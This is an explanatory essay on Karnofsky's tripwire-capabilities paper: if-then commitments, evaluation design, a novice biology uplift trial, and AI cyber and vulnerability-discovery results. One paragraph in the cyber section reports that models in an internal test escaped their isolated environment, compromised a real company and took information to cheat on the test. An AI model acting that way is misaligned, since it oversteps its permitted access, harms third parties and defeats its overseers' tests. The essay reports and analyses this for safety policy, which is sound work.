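# Karnofsky's "A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI"

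## If-then commitments and the case for them

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* is a paper by Holden Karnofsky, published on 10 December 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank where he was then a visiting scholar. Karnofsky identifies six capabilities that future AI models might acquire and tentatively argues that each could be dangerous enough for developers to decide on precautions in advance. The paper builds on the idea of an *if-then commitment*, which he had explained in another Carnegie paper that September. In such a commitment, a developer promises that if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay releasing the model, or delay further development, until they are.

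Capability X is the *tripwire capability*, or tripwire. It could pose a catastrophic risk, so it triggers demanding safeguards, which Karnofsky calls risk mitigations. His stock example is the ability to talk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Some safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help from a model, which is difficult because of *jailbreaks*, prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. Others protect the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, because anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its restrictions.

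Developers test for tripwire capabilities with evaluations, or evals. Many are simple question-and-answer tests. Others measure *uplift*, how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Karnofsky's December paper adds the *limit eval*, the hardest test of a tripwire capability that anyone could run in practice, which serves as a backstop and as a target for tests that are easier to run. The reason for each tripwire comes from a *threat model*, an account of who could cause what harm with the capability, and by what steps. A company's *safety framework* is its published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards.

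### Karnofsky and his interests

Karnofsky came to AI policy from philanthropy. He co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and then Open Philanthropy, which the Carnegie Endowment's page *Holden Karnofsky* describes as one of the largest philanthropic funders of AI risk reduction since 2015. In 2023 he worked with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to define the first "responsible scaling policies" and argue for them in public. METR's page *Holden Karnofsky* lists him as a former unpaid advisor.

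Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and through her he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He disclosed this at the end of the tripwire paper. Readers had pressed him on it when he announced his move to Carnegie in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024). He answered that Amodei had no immediate plan to give up all her shares, which carry voting rights, and that he could not claim impartiality even if she did. He also said that the measures he advocated would probably lower the shares' value if they had any effect. That is plausible for a strict commitment, but less obvious for a rule modelled on what Anthropic already does, because such a rule might burden its rivals more than it burdens Anthropic. Mathews and Goldman reported for Fortune, in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (2025), that Karnofsky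 joined Anthropic in January 2025, a month after the tripwire paper came out, to work on its safety framework.

### Where the idea came from

The practice began about a month before it got its name. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* dates the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to 19 September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and requires stricter precautions at each higher level. Anthropic's announcement of the policy said the company would have to pause training if its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to take the matching precautions. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general scheme, in which a developer states what level of capability its present protections can handle and when it would have to stop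 until they improve. METR, then called ARC Evals, credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content and thanked Karnofsky for help with framing and language.

Karnofsky takes the phrase "if-then commitments" from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The phrase already appears in the version they circulated that October, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They wanted companies to say promptly what they would do if they found "red-line" capabilities in their systems, as a stopgap until regulation was complete. They also wanted governments, in the meantime, to acquire the power to license and halt the development of exceptionally capable systems.

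OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to define thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The number of signatories later grew to twenty. As of November 2025, eight of them had still not published the framework they had promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

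### The argument of September 2024

Karnofsky made his full case in the Carnegie Endowment paper *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). It starts from people's disagreement, often bitter, about when dangerous AI will arrive. Some expect it within a few years and others never. Both groups can accept the same conditional promise, because those who think dangerous models are close expect it to bring real safeguards soon, while those who think they are remote expect companies to run some tests and otherwise carry on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) repeats the point that, apart from the testing, the commitments need not slow AI development unless their conditions are met.

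In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on the current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global, regulation-backed pause on general improvements in AI capabilities. He turned to conditional pauses because he saw no coalition for an immediate one, and because he feared that a partly enforced pause would leave AI development to the people least worried about the risks. He pointed out that people can agree on some conditions for a pause and still think that other conditions would justify one.

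How good a compromise this is depends on how accurate the tests are. METR had made the same appeal to both camps a year earlier, on the condition that the evaluations were accurate enough. If a test misses a dangerous capability, the worried side has given up its demand for a pause and received nothing in return. If tests keep raising false alarms, the other side has to take unnecessary precautions. The commitment moves the dispute from dates to thresholds and test results. Evidence can settle more of this dispute than of one over dates, though people who disagree about the danger will also tend to disagree about where to set the threshold.

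Karnofsky hoped the same approach would help with open models, whose developers publish the weights. Publication lets many more people build on a model and study its risks, but it also lets anyone remove its safeguards. He left open whether any particular tripwire should bar publication. He wanted the two sides to stop arguing over whether open models are good or bad and instead ask which capabilities would make publication unsafe and how to test for them.

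Karnofsky also argues that if-then commitments help the people who have to carry them out. Test designers can focus on whether a particular model is close to a particular tripwire. They can then build a few slow, expensive tests that answer this well, and cheaper ones that approximate those. Managers who expect their company's models to reach a tripwire in a certain number of years can work backwards to the security staff and jailbreak defences they will need by then. Anthropic, for example, reported that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting the standard for its third safety level in time. If companies may release powerful models only with strong safeguards, they also have a commercial reason to compete at building those safeguards.

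Tests take time, and a model may improve while they run, so Karnofsky recommends a *safety buffer*, which means requiring safeguards once tests suggest that a tripwire capability is near. Anthropic's 2023 policy set a numerical buffer. The company would test its models at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. It aimed to have its tests trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute of the level that worried it. A model that narrowly avoided triggering the tests could then grow fourfold before the next round and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level. This calculation holds only if danger rises fairly smoothly with effective compute. A sudden jump, or a new technique that makes a finished model more capable, could use up the buffer without anyone noticing.

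Karnofsky intended if-then commitments to lead to law. On his example timeline, more companies, governments and civil society groups would publish voluntary commitments over the next one to two years, while those that already had commitments tested and improved them. Formal industry standards and outside audits would start to matter after one to two years. Regulation could follow once practices were mature enough to standardise, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now", or around autumn 2026. Until then, he thought it was too early for policymakers to prescribe particular commitments, though they could press companies to make some.

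### The limits he conceded

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold by themselves. Companies will race towards large commercial opportunities, and as a given level of capability gets cheaper, more developers will reach it, including some that have promised nothing. He thought voluntary policies were probably the fastest way to learn what works, but that regulation and likely international coordination must then take over, with stricter rules than developers would write for themselves. He also warned that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, nobody should assume the commitments would be ready for them.

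A harder problem is that no test can prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A model that fails may succeed with different prompts, further training or better tools. Karnofsky proposes having skilled people try hard to get the best performance out of the model, and keeping a buffer. He admits that this will not satisfy people who think the risks are huge and close. Bengio and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the same problem. They wanted developers to carry the burden of proof by making a structured argument, or "safety case", that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. Under an if-then commitment, development normally continues until a test gives cause for alarm. The two approaches give much the same result while models fail easy tests, because failing an easy test is decent evidence that a model is safe. Their results differ once models pass the easy tests and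 the hard ones are slow, costly or unavailable.

If-then commitments are for harms that people can foresee and prevent, above all single catastrophes. For harm that builds up through many small incidents, Karnofsky thinks it may be better to watch for trouble and react. People may also prepare for the wrong catastrophe. His reply to this objection is stronger, because many different threats call for the same safeguards. Good protection for model weights, for example, is useful against thieves with almost any purpose, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

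If responsible developers stop at a tripwire and others do not, the commitment could also put the least responsible developers in the lead. Karnofsky observes that nearly every way of reducing AI risk has this problem, apart from racing ahead and hoping for the best. Weak security could lead to a similar result, since a reckless group could steal a careful company's model and run it with few precautions. For rivals that build their own models, he suggests an *escape clause*, which lets a developer drop its commitment if a less careful competitor is about to overtake it.

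Much depends on how a company words that clause. Karnofsky's one-sentence version applies if someone outside the commitment is close to building a more capable model. The sample language from METR, which he quotes in a note, is much stricter. The developer must have strong reason to think that others are proceeding with comparably dangerous models, and must have exhausted other ways of reducing the risk. It must also tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own work is no longer safe. A company could use the short version quietly and early, whereas using METR's would be a public emergency. Both leave the decision to the developer, which has an interest in the answer. In 2024 Karnofsky hoped the situation was not imminent, because the few companies likely to build the next generation of leading models had all shown interest in such commitments. The problem of rivals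 had returned by February 2026, when Anthropic revised its policy.

### Why he published a sketch

The tripwire paper offers five criteria for choosing a threshold and six candidates, but does not analyze any of them thoroughly. Karnofsky developed the list by talking with company teams, the US and British AI safety institutes and outside specialists, then roughly estimating the possible damage and redrafting several times. None of the threat models behind the list had yet been set out in an in-depth public report. He defended publishing anyway by arguing that AI companies were scaling up their systems without waiting for such analysis, and so should not wait for it before committing to safeguards.

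Six days later he gave the fuller argument in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). Mature industries assess risk rigorously, but their risks are easier to assess. Nuclear engineers can put probabilities on a limited set of accidents that would damage a reactor core, and drug regulators check for effects on health measures chosen beforehand. Concerns about AI range from weapons to the labour market and mostly involve systems that do not exist yet, so there are no past accidents from which to estimate frequencies. Good ways to assess these risks may not exist until after dangerous models do. Judging by other industries, mature risk management could take decades to develop. Karnofsky thinks this weakens the case for holding back either AI or regulation until risk management matures.

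He instead proposes treating a safety framework like a first software release, where the company publishes something usable, finds out what is wrong with it, and revises it. On this view, critics should focus less on a framework's lack of rigour and more on how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the questions it listed as open. He found that companies fell short by that standard too, since they had made few public revisions and many had published nothing.

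The comparison with software is imperfect because users report a faulty product within days, while a faulty safeguard against a rare catastrophe may look fine until the catastrophe happens. Running the tests and building the defences teaches a company what is practical, but much less about whether the threshold was in the right place. Revision can also loosen a promise as easily as tighten it. Karnofsky's own example of a company learning from experience is Anthropic's 2024 policy revision, and many of its changes made the policy more flexible.

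Governments cannot iterate so freely, because every amendment to a law means another political fight. Karnofsky therefore suggested laws that require companies to publish risk practices with certain general features, such as outside audits, but let the companies decide the details. Legislators could also guide how courts handle lawsuits over actual or imminent harm, or set up expert institutes that publish advice without the power to enforce it. They could later give those institutes more or less power, depending on the credibility the institutes had earned.

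## How to choose a tripwire

A capability has to meet five criteria to get onto Karnofsky's list, and each criterion removes a different kind of candidate.

### The five criteria

A tripwire needs a plausible threat model. An AI model with the capability would have to add to the risks society already faces if a company released it widely without special safeguards. This excludes abilities that are impressive but lead to no particular harm. It also excludes help that people can easily get elsewhere, such as textbook explanations of an alarming subject.

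A tripwire capability must also require safeguards that are hard to build. If a quick, cheap fix would remove most of the risk, a company can apply it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible, so it doesn't need to promise to delay a release. Karnofsky has in mind safeguards that take long preparation and perhaps new inventions. His examples include defences against jailbreaks and theft of the model weights, and a plan for preventing, detecting or countering "rogue" AI, meaning models that seek power against their developers' intentions.

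Without those safeguards, the potential damage must be very high. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of costing it more than $10 billion. He reasoned that safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the value of the beneficial AI uses they delay or restrict. Expected damage is a loss multiplied by its probability. For example, using invented probabilities, a 2% chance of losing $100 billion and a 20% chance of losing $10 billion both come to $2 billion. A safeguard that halved either risk would be worth up to $1 billion.

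This criterion eliminates many candidates, because Karnofsky counts only the damage that would happen despite society's countermeasures. His example is a model that is very useful for large-scale fraud. After the first cases, banks would spend more on detecting fraud, partly with the same kind of AI, and could limit the opportunity before the losses became too great. Fraud therefore doesn't meet the criterion, even though the threat is plausible. This argument depends on how fast banks react. Fraud consists of many separate losses, so banks can learn from the early ones what to look for. An engineered pandemic, by contrast, could do most of its damage the first time. If criminals could take tens of billions of dollars before banks adapted, fraud would belong on the list.

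The description of a tripwire must be precise enough for someone to design a limit eval from it. Early company frameworks were too vague for this. OpenAI's referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" and Google's to "significantly enabling" a non-expert, and two sensible teams could build very different tests for either phrase. The vagueness did little harm while models failed easy tests, because those models were far from dangerous under any interpretation. Karnofsky wanted more precise descriptions for when models began to pass, but he limited himself to tests that a developer could in principle run, and use for decisions, within a year or so. A model that passes a limit eval might still be unable to cause harm outside the laboratory, but no practical test would be left to show this. He argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability,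 and introduce the burdensome safeguards.

Developers can also use the limit eval to interpret tests that are easier to run. Suppose that passing the limit eval requires certain knowledge. If a quiz shows that a model lacks it, the developer can conclude that the model would fail the limit eval. Passing the quiz is much weaker evidence that the model would pass the limit eval, because it may still lack other things the eval requires.

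Finally, the capability should be one that might arrive fairly soon. Karnofsky mostly keeps to things that some humans can already do, without trying to forecast dates, and asks what would happen if many copies of an AI model could do them for many users. He pictures AI as a remote worker who can talk, write code and use the internet, so he excludes tasks such as spying in person. He also drops a capability if another one on the list would give early warning of it.

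OpenAI adopted similar criteria in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The company tracks a category of risk closely if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so OpenAI has no equivalent of Karnofsky's lower bar of $10 billion. Harm is net new if people could not already cause it, on that scale or at that cost, without frontier AI. The last condition would exclude most fraud, and it has the advantage of stating a principle that Karnofsky only illustrates with an example. OpenAI does not ask whether the safeguards are hard to build. It uses its criteria to pick areas to watch and then sets capability thresholds within each area, while Karnofsky uses his to pick the thresholds.

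Karnofsky applied his criteria informally. He began with four areas that nearly everyone working on dangerous capabilities already watched: chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion, and AI's ability to act autonomously. After talking with specialists, he and collaborators from other organisations estimated the damage from each credible threat with and without strict safeguards. He called this process "not near sufficient" and said that further analysis might shorten or expand the list. Because he started from familiar areas, the process was unlikely to turn up a danger that everyone had missed. He suggested that future work include a formal exercise to map all plausible threats.

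### Weapons advice for a nonexpert

The first tripwire on the list is AI that could advise a nonexpert on a chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky imagines a person with a college education and moderate amounts of time and money, but no deep expertise. A model reaches the tripwire if it can advise this person as well as a human expert could, giving them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. In the notes to his September paper, Karnofsky gives illustrative figures for such a threshold: a budget of $50,000, six months of work and a chance of success above 10%.

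The threat model starts from the fact that few people know how to make such a weapon, and even fewer also want to. A model that could replace the expert would let anyone who wanted to make one do so. This is true only if remote advice can get a novice through the practical work. Karnofsky wrote only that it might, and noted that researchers were trying to find out.

The candidate meets the other criteria fairly easily. The safeguards are hard to build, since developers would need reliable protection against jailbreaks and secure storage of the weights. For the scale of damage, Karnofsky cites the United Nations' figure of trillions of dollars in output lost to COVID-19. The assistance could all take place online, through text, pictures and video. The case is weakest on countermeasures, because society might control the risk by restricting access to key materials and technologies. Karnofsky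 concedes this, but thinks it prudent to prepare for the world as it is. That is consistent with his treatment of fraud only if the restrictions would come too late. They might well, because banks lose money from the first fraud, while nobody has such a direct reason to tighten controls before a first attack.

The ideal test of whether a model has a tripwire capability would be an experiment in which determined, reasonably talented nonexperts try to produce and release a particular weapon, using basic equipment, public sources and the model. A control group would have everything except the model. The experiment would measure how often people with the model succeeded and whether they did better than the control group. Nobody can run this experiment, because it would involve making and releasing weapons. Karnofsky instead proposes laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work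 but use harmless materials and take less time. Automatically graded multiple-choice questions are much cheaper and can identify models that are clearly not capable enough.

Even the safe version needs a lot of people. Suppose that 5% of the control group would succeed, and 15% of the people with the model. An experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about 140 people in each group. The calculation is the present author's, using the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

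n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85)]² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 140

Detecting a tripling of the success rate therefore takes 280 novices, each needing laboratory space and weeks of free time. By the same formula, distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 5% one takes about 435 people per group.

### Laboratory trials with novices

Hands-on trials were very small until recently. In a 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, researchers gave one group of novices internet access and another both internet access and an AI model. The pilot had only ten participants, so the researchers could not learn much about the size of any effect.

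*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger trial, which the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, helped fund the trial, and staff at Anthropic and five other AI developers helped with the design and operations. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the study, had earlier given Karnofsky detailed comments on the tripwire paper.

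The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous exchanges. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and four hours of practice with language models, but no scientific instruction. The staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

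The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around a large effect, and the specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed also expected one.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Average forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
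| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The models may have helped with smaller steps. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without them, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also tended to get further through the procedures before they stopped. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

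So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from the control group's 6.6% to about 12%, which is above Karnofsky's illustrative 10%. By my calculation, the result of 4 out of 77 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

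The trial is still decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 had not reached this tripwire. The tasks were easier than a real attempt, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, and almost everyone still failed. But other features of the trial could have made the models look weaker than they were. Participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, much less than six months of steady work, and could not study between sessions. Many made limited use of the models, and 40% of those who had them never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

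The trial also lacked a comparison that Karnofsky had suggested, a group of novices advised by a human expert. His tripwire depends on whether a model can match such an adviser. Without that group, nobody can tell whether the models gave worse advice than an expert would have, or whether eight weeks was too short for even the best advice to be enough.

Tests on a computer gave very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models did significantly better than novices with only the internet, and also outperformed experts. The samples were small. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with scientific training and programming skills did the more technical tasks. These results are compatible with those from the laboratory,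 because practical work also requires manual skill, which knowing the answers does not provide.

This leaves developers without a cheap test that can still reassure them. METR (2026) published lessons one of the trial's authors drew from running it. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, so question tests could no longer rule out much. The laboratory trial was more informative, but it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The author proposes holding such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the quick tests that companies run on each new model. This would suit companies that can tighten their safeguards after a release, but not developers that publish their models' weights, because they can't recall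 the weights if the next trial shows that a model is dangerous.

### How much risk is too much

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend deciding how much risk is acceptable before choosing capability thresholds. A *risk threshold* is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. American aviation regulators, for example, allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. For AI, a company or regulator would choose such a limit and work out how a model could lead to the harm. It would then identify the capabilities at which the risk would exceed the limit and the safeguards that would keep it below. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to choose the limit.

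Whether a 10% success rate is the right place to set the weapons-advice tripwire depends on how many people would attempt an attack. If one nonexpert a year tried with a model's help, a 10% success rate would mean an average of one successful attack every ten years. With one attempt a century, the average would be one every thousand years. Karnofsky's illustrative figures cover the novice's money, time and chance of success, but setting a risk threshold would also require estimating the number of attempts and deciding what rate of attacks society would accept.

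Koessler and colleagues do not want companies to base their decisions mainly on such estimates yet, because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable and a company that had to stay under a numerical limit would have a reason to produce low ones. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying primarily on the capability thresholds. Karnofsky's method is a rough version of this. He uses his $10 billion and $100 billion figures to help choose which capabilities belong on the list, and developers then test for those capabilities. But he does not state a limit on the risk that may remain once the safeguards are in place, and without one it is hard to say when the safeguards are good enough.

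Companies have also done little to define how much risk they would tolerate. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues grant that low scores may be natural in so young a field, but a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so immaturity explains only part of the shortfall. A year after Karnofsky complained of vague tripwires, outsiders still often could not tell from a framework what a company would do. California can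 now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, and vague wording makes a violation harder to prove.

Even with more precise thresholds, measuring what a model can do would still be a problem. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. Karnofsky had already conceded that failing a test shows little about what a model cannot do. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that developers should not rely mainly on evaluations to ensure that AI is safe. Open Philanthropy, the funder that Karnofsky co-founded, has also warned that capability evaluations are not on track to do what people expect of them.

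The objection matters when a model fails a limit eval, because development then continues based on a result that better users or tools might overturn. It doesn't affect what Karnofsky says about a model that passes, because a developer needs only a lower bound on the model's capabilities to act. The problem is more serious for some tripwires than for others. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators can assess certain misuse risks with enough effort, but they see much less hope of robustly assessing the risks from AI that acts autonomously. Weapons advice for nonexperts is a good candidate for assessment, because novices in a laboratory are reasonably similar to the people in the threat model.

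Developers can rely less on the tests if they build safeguards early. The trial author writing for METR advises companies to have them ready before a trial shows an urgent need, since the filters that block weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to build. Early use would also give companies time to correct filters that turn away legitimate scientists.

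## The other five tripwires and where AI stands on them

The other five candidate tripwires concern state weapons and hacking programmes, the supply of software flaws, elections and the pace of AI research. These are much harder to reproduce in a test than novices' work in a laboratory, but Karnofsky sketched a limit eval for each. As of December 2026, the evidence that AI has reached a tripwire is strongest for the discovery of software vulnerabilities. For advanced weapons and persuasion, the measurements are too indirect or too old to show whether AI has reached the tripwires.

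### Advanced weapons

A model reaches this tripwire if it could help several moderately resourced states develop, produce and deploy chemical or biological weapons at least as well as a well-resourced team of top experts could have in 2023. The year is fixed so that the threshold doesn't rise as experts start to use AI. The model might do a leading scientist's work on design and engineering, or contribute to specialised software such as biological design tools.

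More states could then run secret weapons programmes, because consulting a model is easier and less risky than recruiting leading scientists to a covert project. This would raise the risk of war or of an accidental release. Karnofsky points out that an engineered weapon could do significantly more damage than a natural pandemic. Unlike with the cyber tripwires, he expresses no doubts about the scale of the damage. The safeguards would also have to be stronger than those for nonexpert advice, since a state could put serious effort into jailbreaking a model or stealing its weights.

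For the limit eval, people with some expertise, such as the staff of a second-tier weapons programme, would attempt safe and legal tasks that ordinarily take a top expert. Karnofsky's precedent is the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s. To learn how easily another country could get nuclear weapons, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design one. They had basic support but no classified information, and they produced a credible design in about three years. They did not have to obtain nuclear material or build anything, so the experiment measured only how scarce the knowledge was.

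Written tests of AI models have the same gap. In late 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that Anthropic seemed to rely mostly on a text-based uplift trial to show that Claude Opus 4.5 was below a similar threshold. The model was extremely close to the threshold, and he thought it was unclear how much confidence the trial deserved. He still believed Opus 4.5 was very likely below it, partly because he assumed continuity with earlier models, but he would have been much less sure based on Anthropic's published evidence alone.

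CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, cites a study in which nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. The 2025 laboratory trial found no such advantage in practical work. But state scientists already have the laboratories and practical skills that those novices lacked, so a good written plan could help them more. A text-based trial may be better evidence about this tripwire than about the one for nonexperts.

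The guide also describes work from 2026 in which researchers used AI models trained on genomes to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 produced viable viruses. The project needed expert staff, specially tuned models and extensive laboratory screening, so the method would be of little use to a novice. CSIS suggests that AI may help a well-resourced laboratory more, which is the kind of user Karnofsky has in mind. Neither this work nor the written tests compare a second-tier team using AI with the top experts of 2023, so it is unknown whether AI has reached the tripwire.

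### Cyber operations

Karnofsky proposes two cyber tripwires, one broad and one narrow. A model reaches the broad one if it could make a moderately resourced state as good at remote hacking as the leading intelligence services, especially at stealing model weights or disabling critical infrastructure. Such a state could attack many power and water plants at once or steal secrets on a large scale. It could also use one stolen model to help steal the next.

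His limit eval would give the model to cyber specialists like those employed by a moderately resourced state. They would attempt attacks as difficult as those the leading services have carried out, against organisations that had agreed to take part. Like professional security testers, they would leave sensitive data alone and explain how they got in.

The narrow tripwire is AI that dramatically speeds up the discovery of new, high-value vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use) or exploits (methods of using those flaws). Its limit eval would give vulnerability researchers early access to a model and check whether they found and exploited flaws much faster. The danger is that attackers could acquire vulnerabilities faster than defenders could repair them.

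Karnofsky thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for both cyber tripwires than for some others. His main example is NotPetya, a 2017 attack that relied largely on two exploits and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage, the lower of his two bars. If such exploits became far more common and defenders could not compensate, he thought damage could plausibly reach tens of billions of dollars a year. But many years pass without an attack of that size, and an exploit is only one part of what an attacker needs. Software developers might also use the same AI to fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

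The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has come closest to testing the broad tripwire. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an attack exercise on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network with a security firm and expected the test to remain unsolved for much longer.

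| OpenAI model | Runs that broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in earlier tests of this kind. However, the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability under its own framework, and AISI said its results supported that rating for both Astra models.

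This goes beyond Karnofsky's tripwire in one respect, because these models worked alone and he imagined AI helping human specialists. A state could run hundreds of such attacks for the price of one specialist. It falls short in other respects, because leading intelligence services break into real organisations whose staff are trying to stop them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a test on real software and hardware, the model's success rate on "Hard" challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. These labels are a rough guide to how difficult the challenges are for models, since GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was lower on "Easy" challenges (14%) than on "Hard" ones.

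Models have also broken into a real company without anyone asking them to. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber test had escaped their isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. According to CSIS, they then compromised the AI company Hugging Face and took information that helped them cheat on the test. Together with AISI's results, this is strong evidence that a moderately resourced state would gain a lot from such models, but it does not establish that the state would match the best services.

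Any fixed test may also become outdated quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models substantially exceeded both trends.

### The flood of vulnerabilities

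The narrow tripwire has much more direct evidence, because organisations publish the vulnerabilities they find. The research group Epoch AI counted the serious ones that 21 notable organisations disclosed each month. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline that month and 262% above it in May. It rose to about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July, roughly five times the highest monthly total before the announcement.

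In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR compared public data from several fields. It found that the discovery of vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat, while the discovery of optimisations had not accelerated dramatically. According to Kovacs's *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), Google found that vulnerabilities discovered by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

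Some of the increase is probably due to more searching, since Anthropic and OpenAI both began using their models to secure critical software after April. Severity ratings are also an imperfect measure of a flaw's value to an attacker. But a fivefold rise within four months is hard to explain without AI, and Karnofsky's threshold concerns how fast people can find flaws, regardless of who they are. AI has therefore very probably crossed this tripwire.

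Finding vulnerabilities is different from causing the damage he feared. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that attackers had exploited few of these flaws, and a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck judged that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) described a measurable effect on exploitation as well. Public data also exclude any flaws that criminals or governments find and keep secret.

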